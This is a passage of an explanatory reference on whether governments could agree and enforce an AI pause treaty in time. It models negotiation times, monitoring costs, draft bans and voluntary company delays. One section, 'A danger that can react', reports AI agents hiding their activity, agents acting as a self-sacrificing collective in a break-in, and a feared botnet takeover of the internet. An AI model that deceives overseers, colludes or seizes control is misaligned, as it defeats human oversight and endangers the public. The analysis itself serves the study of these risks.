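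A forecast that moves this much could also move back, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's comparison supports taking forecasts of rapid progress seriously, though it covers too short a period to show who is right about an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, recounts the writer Ramez Naam's argument, made in September, that one is not imminent. Smith doubts that the AI safety debate should centre on an intelligence explosion.

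The response window could close later or earlier than these dates. People might still be able to shut down dangerous systems for some time after AI takes over AI research. But Christiano warned that China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving, and that American companies could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong.

The start of the window is uncertain too. Guest counts it from when alarm is strong enough to make extreme measures possible. Alarm in Washington probably hasn't reached that level, since President Trump was still opposing global regulation in November 2026. If it comes late, states will have little time to reach an agreement even if the technology develops slowly.

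### The chance of agreeing in time

The following example is this reference's own calculation. It uses Guest's median of four years for an agreement, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. The response window has a wider 90% interval, from a quarter of its median to four times its median. Both times follow lognormal distributions, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. A negotiation is then as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it. Guest also had a roughly lognormal distribution in mind. The example treats the two times as independent.

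Governments agree in time if the agreement takes less time than the window lasts:

chance of agreeing in time = Φ( ln(W ÷ A) ÷ √(0.42² + 0.84²) )

W is the median window and A is the median time to an agreement. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. The standard deviations of the two logarithms are 0.42 (ln 2 ÷ 1.645) and 0.84 (ln 4 ÷ 1.645). The divisor is 1.645 because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre.

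For a two-year window, ln(2 ÷ 4) is −0.69, and the square root is 0.94. Dividing gives −0.74, and about 23% of a bell curve lies below that point. The last column of the table also allows for Guest's 40% chance that serious negotiations happen at all:

| Median response window | Chance of agreeing in time, given serious talks | Chance including the 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7% | 3% |
| 2 years | 23% | 9% |
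| 4 years | 50% | 20% |
| 8 years | 77% | 31% |

The chance depends only on the ratio of the two medians, as long as the spreads stay the same. A two-year window and a four-year negotiation give the same 23% as a six-month window and a one-year negotiation. Halving the time governments need therefore raises the chance as much as doubling the window. For the same reason, nobody can call a four-year negotiation fast or slow without an estimate of the window.

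Uncertainty about the window's length raises the chance of agreeing in time when the window is probably short. If the window were certain to last exactly two years, the chance would be 5% instead of 23%. Most of the 23% therefore comes from the possibility that the window lasts longer than expected. With an eight-year window, uncertainty instead lowers the chance from 95% to 77%.

Independence is probably the weakest assumption, because governments might hurry when the danger was close and take their time when it wasn't. If the two logarithms had a correlation of 0.5, the chance for a two-year window would fall from 23% to 17%, and the chance for an eight-year window would rise from 77% to 83%. The chance falls in the first case because the median negotiation still takes four years. Governments that negotiate faster when the window is short must therefore negotiate more slowly when it is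 long, so they finish too late in some cases where they would otherwise have agreed in time.

The example also depends on Guest being right that fear would speed up an agreement. If the median time to an agreement were 11 years, as it was from consensus warning to binding limit in the five historical cases, even a four-year window would give only a 14% chance of an agreement in time. Including the time countries take to comply makes a smaller difference. Adding six months to Guest's median for this lowers the chance for a two-year window from 23% to about 19%.

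Suppose extreme alarm began today and states had until AI took over AI research to reach an agreement. If that happened at the end of 2027, they would have about a year and a 7% chance of agreeing in time. If it happened in 2040, Erdil's median, they would have about 13 years and an 89% chance. But if governments became alarmed only in 2036, four of those 13 years would remain and the chance would drop to 50%.

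Erdil's view includes a modest chance of something very fast, so a single bell curve doesn't fit it well. A rough model might give a 20% chance of a one-year window and an 80% chance of a 13-year one. Governments would then have about a 73% chance of agreeing in time. The one-year case accounts for about two-thirds of the 27% chance that they don't, so someone who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely still has reason to prepare for one.

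### How a pause gets harder to enforce

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long an agreement could last if governments did sign one in time. In Gan's model, a leading country and a rival both pause work on more capable AI for 36 months but continue safety research. They also keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A country that cheats late in the pause can therefore work much faster than one that cheats at the start.

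The rival begins six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up. This is because it gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. If its own research ran at a constant speed, the relationship would be:

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the rival's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. If learning provides about 80% of the rival's progress, u is about 3.9 and the formula gives 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. Gan's full model also lets research speed up as AI improves.

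During the pause the gap in capability stays the same, but the catch-up time shrinks:

| Month when the rival starts cheating | Months needed to catch up | Monitoring needed (detections per month) | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

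The last two columns depend on what each country wants. Gan assumes that continued cooperation is worth 2.5 to each of them before monitoring costs and an open race is worth 1.0. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the other side doesn't respond in time. If it does, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only the 1.0 of an open race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught in time, p, satisfies:

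1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32%. Detection happens at random, at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of detecting a breach within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). For that chance to reach 32%, m × w has to be at least 0.383. A shorter catch-up time, w, requires more monitoring.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, where m is the number of detections per month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056 detections per month. At that rate, inspectors need 0.383 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of catching a cheater. About 18.9 months into the pause, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost the countries more than the agreement is worth to them. The AI 2040 plan calls for a five-year pause.

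If monitoring costs half as much, inspectors need only about 3.4 months and the agreement holds through month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, inspectors need 13.8 months, but only 12 are available at the start, so the countries never agree. The agreement also ends sooner if the leader reacts slowly to a breach. It lasts until month 14.8 if the leader takes a month to restart its programme after discovering the breach, and until month 10.9 if it takes two.

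The model's weakest inputs are the values that countries place on each outcome, which Gan chose for illustration. In a variant, Gan replaced the assumed risks with those the model generates, about an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3% with a full pause. The leader would then rather tolerate a breach than answer it with a race, so its threat to restart isn't believable until after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. Cooperation can then last only until month 10.4.

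Gan also assumes that a rival that secretly breaks the pause wins by overtaking the leader's paused AI. But in the model's simulation, a leader that waits out the whole pause and then restarts still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating might therefore gain the rival much less than Gan assumes, unless the rival could use its temporary lead to do something decisive.

Deterrence is also a rather low standard, because a cheater who faces a 32% chance of detection still succeeds 68% of the time. Governments that feared a catastrophe might want to cut that success rate to 10%. By Gan's formula, this would cost each country about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

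The United States and China may be more evenly matched than the two countries in Gan's main example. A rival that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Two such countries could not reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost. Between near equals, inspections have to work almost from the first day. Guest assumed that negotiators would settle the details of verification during the talks. If inspectors instead needed a year to get started after the pause began, they would miss more than half of the 18.9 months in Gan's main example.

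## Do the old delays apply to AI, and what could be done about them?

The old delays are probably a fair guide to how long governments would need to write a treaty on AI, but they don't show how much time is available. A deal on AI could come sooner than most because few states and companies can build the most advanced systems. But AI could bring far more profit and military power than CFCs did, which makes it harder to give up. Most measures that a company or a single country can take alone would gain days or months of time. The plans that could gain years depend on the United States and China, which have not started negotiating a treaty.

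### Why a deal might come sooner

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the United States or China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that these companies need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Restricting AI development therefore looks more like the 1963 test ban, which needed three states, than like action on climate change. But the two countries could not restrict it alone for long. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement the next country would catch up with them in a couple of years.

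Fear might also speed up the talks, as Guest assumed in estimating that an agreement would take four years, but it could just as well speed up the race to build AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) suggests that leaders may see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss and a catastrophe as a possible, later one, in which case fear would lead them to build faster.

Leaders can skip ratification by making informal promises, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991, but those promises came without inspections, and AI companies would probably want more assurance. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modelled on the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mechanism would require a credible way for the leading companies to show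 that they had slowed down. The United States and the Soviet Union took six years, from 1981 to 1987, to negotiate their treaty on those missiles.

National laws could come first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's own plan begins with an international deal. The American ban on CFC spray cans is an encouraging precedent because it gave American companies a reason to want the same rules abroad. Dasdan warns, however, that strict national rules could push AI development into less cautious countries, since software moves more easily than factories. The data centres that train the largest models are much harder to move than software.

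AI might help diplomats reach agreements. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine AI delegates that exchange their governments' secrets, find a deal both sides prefer, report only the deal and delete the rest. This could solve the problem that negotiators often hide how much they would concede. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect treaties and new institutions to take years, which even superintelligence might not shorten much. People would still have to understand a deal, trust it and vote on it.

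Official schedules can be slow even in an emergency. The US drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

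MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask what would have happened if the past century's events had taken place ten times faster. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual crisis, thought having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier choice. Faster diplomacy could therefore lead to worse decisions, even if it produced a treaty in time.

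### Why it might take longer

Dasdan compares AI with weapons that states have already managed to restrict, and judges that AI looks worse on most of eight points. Six of them are in this table:

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, mainly military | Extreme, both military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible | Not possible |
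| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Visible materials and sites | Software is hard to see, large computing sites less so |
| Reputation | Taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the rating for substitutes seems too pessimistic. Nothing equally powerful can replace a superintelligent system, but companies could earn money by selling more of their existing models, much as the superpowers went on testing bombs underground. The strongest point is probably that civilian and military AI are inseparable, so a country that gave up advanced military AI would also have to give up much of AI's economic value.

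The war in Ukraine shows how strong military pressure can be. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and forecasts for 2025 were above 4.5 million. By one account, jamming and limited range defeat about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones, so both sides have a reason to build drones that can navigate without a radio link. Dasdan calls the war an illustration rather than a test, because the two countries had no drone agreement to break.

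The comparison with arms control is also limited because governments agreed to those treaties after seeing what the weapons did. Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, and governments adopted a comprehensive ban in 1993. The first nuclear attacks came 23 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. With superintelligent AI, governments would have to agree before anyone used it, so Dasdan expects a shorter window. Dasdan calls this a conjecture, and the difference is not a measured result, because the treaty times are observations while the AI window has not yet ended.

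### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether these pressures rule out a deal depends partly on how dangerous each side thinks a race would be. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. A country that races alone gets 100 and leaves the other with 20, and if both race, each gets 40. Any race also carries a chance r of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, so the expected payoffs from racing shrink by a factor of 1 − r. These numbers are invented, but they show why the size of the risk matters:

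| What a country does | Payoff if r is 10% | Payoff if r is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Races while the other holds back | 90 | 50 |
| Holds back along with the other | 60 | 60 |
| Races along with the other | 36 | 20 |
| Holds back while the other races | 18 | 10 |

If the risk is 10%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 50%, each does better by holding back, provided it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. The game changes from one to the other at a risk (r) of 40%, where 100 × (1 − r) = 60. If the countries value a catastrophe at −200 instead of 0, it changes at about 13%.

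Dasdan thinks a prisoner's dilemma is plausible but acknowledges that other researchers see a trust dilemma. Inspections that show each side what the other is doing might be enough in a trust dilemma. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by racing even if it is sure the other will hold back, so an agreement also needs penalties.

Evidence about the danger could therefore help states reach an agreement as much as clever drafting could. That evidence may be hard to get in time, because proof of a catastrophe would come only once it had happened.

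### A danger that can react

Misaligned AI might respond to the talks about it, which none of the five older dangers, such as CFCs and viruses, could do. It might hide what it is doing, as some of OpenAI's agents did in 2026, and many copies could work together while governments negotiated.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. In September, he worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a similar but more capable group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the fastest of the older treaties took more than a year, counting from a scientific warning.

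Paul Christiano asked in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) whether people could keep up with such systems. If people control 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AI controls 1%, people should be able to keep roughly their 99% as long as they can copy whatever the misaligned AI does to gain influence. To copy it, they need similarly capable AI systems that work for them, so the argument is reassuring only if somebody has largely solved alignment.

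Governments would also have to use those systems quickly. A treaty can't respond to an attack within seconds, as a company's defensive AI could, so treaties are probably more useful for preventing dangerous systems than for fighting them. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano described a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. So far people have stopped the agents that misbehaved, none of which came close to a takeover.

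### Preparing before the alarm

Governments could shorten the time between warning and treaty by doing some of the work now. The nuclear accident convention took five months partly because the IAEA had guidelines ready. If similar preparation cut Guest's median negotiation time from four years to three, the chance of agreeing within a two-year window would rise from 23% to 33%, assuming serious talks took place.

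Work on verification is probably worth more than work on treaty wording. Diplomats can rewrite a draft in a week, but nobody can design, test and install monitoring equipment that fast. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would at first need physical access to AI chips, because built-in monitoring that resists tampering isn't ready.

Verification also gets harder with time. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, a system that needs 10²⁴ calculations to train today would need only 10²² after:

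ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Inspectors who look for large data centres would then miss it. Guest expects an agreement to take about this long, so a verification system designed at the start of the talks could be out of date by the end.

Another reason to start early, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that nobody yet knows who will win. A country with a 20% chance of winning a race and controlling everything would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, since the first fifth of the world's wealth is worth much more to it than the last. If the value of a share grows with its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. Once a country has won, it no longer has a reason to share. Rival countries could strike such a deal now, but they would need a way to hold the winner to it.

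### Agreed triggers

A treaty could also contain limits that take effect only when AI reaches an agreed danger level. Governments could negotiate and ratify it before the limits restrict them. Most of the delay would then happen before AI reached that level, but only if governments could agree on what triggers the limits.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a related idea for companies. They would agree not to go beyond certain limits until people got better at understanding and monitoring AI. One of these limits would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

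perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but favors other measures, partly because companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high because it would give almost no probability to words containing that letter. Pachocki acknowledges other weaknesses, including that the measure misses improvements made after a model's main training.

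More fundamentally, Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires much more intrusive inspections. A trigger that takes effect late could therefore be worse than a crude limit that starts early.

### The draft ban

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several existing models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

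Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would check for banned research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. A council led by the United States and China would run the system, and members could use sanctions or stronger measures to disrupt projects outside it. The ban could last for decades.

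Having a draft ready would shorten the negotiations, and the halt it proposes would allow more time to respond. The draft also describes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building, much as governments agreed on ozone research before they limited CFCs. This could bring a first binding duty sooner but would leave the limits for later, and AI may not allow a gap as long as the two and a half years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

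The draft does nothing to create the political will it needs, which Scher and colleagues admit did not exist in 2025. It also leaves the chips in place, so a country that broke the agreement might build a dangerous system before others could stop it. Destroying the chips would give everyone more warning, perhaps a decade, but would also end most current uses of AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips as a compromise.

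### AI 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to a verified slowdown instead of a ban, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and share everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders could check their safety work.

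The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the scenario assumes the United States makes only good choices while other countries behave as they normally would. Ten extra years would be enough for almost any treaty in the historical record, but governments would get them only after reaching the deal. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which leaves much less time to reach the deal than a 2030 date for superintelligence suggests.

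Critics also disagree about what to restrict. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that limits on data centres would fail if researchers kept publishing better algorithms, because someone might eventually build superintelligence on modest hardware. The plan tries to slow such research but favours openness about the results. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would have its own drawback. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other being able to check.

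The choice between the two plans depends largely on how long a deal would last. If it would hold for decades, a ban leaves the most time for safety research. If it would collapse after several years, it makes more sense to allow controlled progress and study alignment on better systems. *AI 2040* says the ban might even be the better plan.

### Agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments design their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would break a treaty. A military agent, for example, would follow orders except where they violated the treaty's limits. This would shorten the delay between agreeing a treaty and seeing its effects, since compliance could begin as soon as governments installed the agents. It might also make a treaty easier to sign, because each side would have less reason to fear that the other would break it.

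The proposal works only if the agents reliably follow the treaty's text, and its purpose where the wording leaves a loophole. A misaligned agent might not do this, so treaty-following agents could help governments keep their promises to each other but would offer little protection against misalignment itself. Each government would also need proof that the other had no secret agents without the restriction, which brings back the problem of inspections. The paper covers only agents that states use, not those of private companies, which build most advanced AI.

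### What a pause by one company buys

Some companies have already slowed down without a treaty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training its models (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no security incident prompted it. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

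Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates of how much these measures would delay dangerous AI. The last column adds each delay to a two-year response window, based on the assumption of serious talks and Guest's four-year median.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Chance of agreeing in time |
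|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23% |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days | 23% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2–5 weeks | 24–25% |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2–5 months | 26–30% |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year | 38% |

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect at two to three days, but thought this was slightly too low. The waits have a similar weakness because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, as Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 14-day wait for each model would delay ASI by 37 days in total. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, the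 waits for six generations of models would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days.

The cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would publish how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and most of the computing power now used to make models more capable would go to customers and safety research. This could be easier to accept than a full pause, since companies would still earn money from their chips. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the extra year to negotiate a lasting deal, and don't expect the year by itself to prevent an AI takeover.

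All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They also leave out the possible political benefits of a pause. A company that gives up some of its lead makes its warnings more believable, and Lifland thinks an American pause could show China that the United States is serious.

Companies can also abandon voluntary pauses whenever they like, as the nuclear powers did with their testing moratorium in 1961. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

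The length of delay needed depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary, and that the United States can't get them without China's cooperation because the US lead is too short. A strict national cap might almost be enough if Amodei is right, but Lifland's view would require an international agreement.

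### The case against acting early

Early rules may be wrong and hard to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major treaty on outer space has hardly changed in almost 60 years. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. The training limits in the draft ban could become outdated too, since the same amount of computing produces more capable models each year. The draft would let members revise the numbers, much as the Montreal Protocol allows adjustments, but that doesn't help if the treaty limits the wrong thing.

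Delaying AI would also postpone its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. If the delay also reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 83 million of the 8.3 billion people alive today. Under these invented assumptions, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.7 points. People who think the risk is tiny, or that a delay would barely reduce it, could reasonably oppose one.

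An agreement could concentrate power as well. Dasdan warns that putting all advanced AI into one global project would end the race but might allow permanent, even totalitarian, control. The draft ban doesn't go that far, although it requires governments to track chips and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people could control superintelligence. Both dangers seem real. Limits on what inspectors may collect, enforceable in court, would reduce the danger from an agreement without giving up the ban.

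Governments probably give the most weight to the objection that a rival would gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing in that essay that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A wait that set them back two to five months would use up much of a six-month lead, and a one-year slowdown could use up all of it.

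But a slower leader also leaves its rivals less to copy. In Gan's model, the rival at first makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, so any American delay would also delay China, though by less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. One option is tighter controls on chip exports, although they could make China less willing to negotiate. The United States could also pause first and resume if talks failed, which is roughly what Lifland recommends. That would risk part of its lead for a chance at an agreement.
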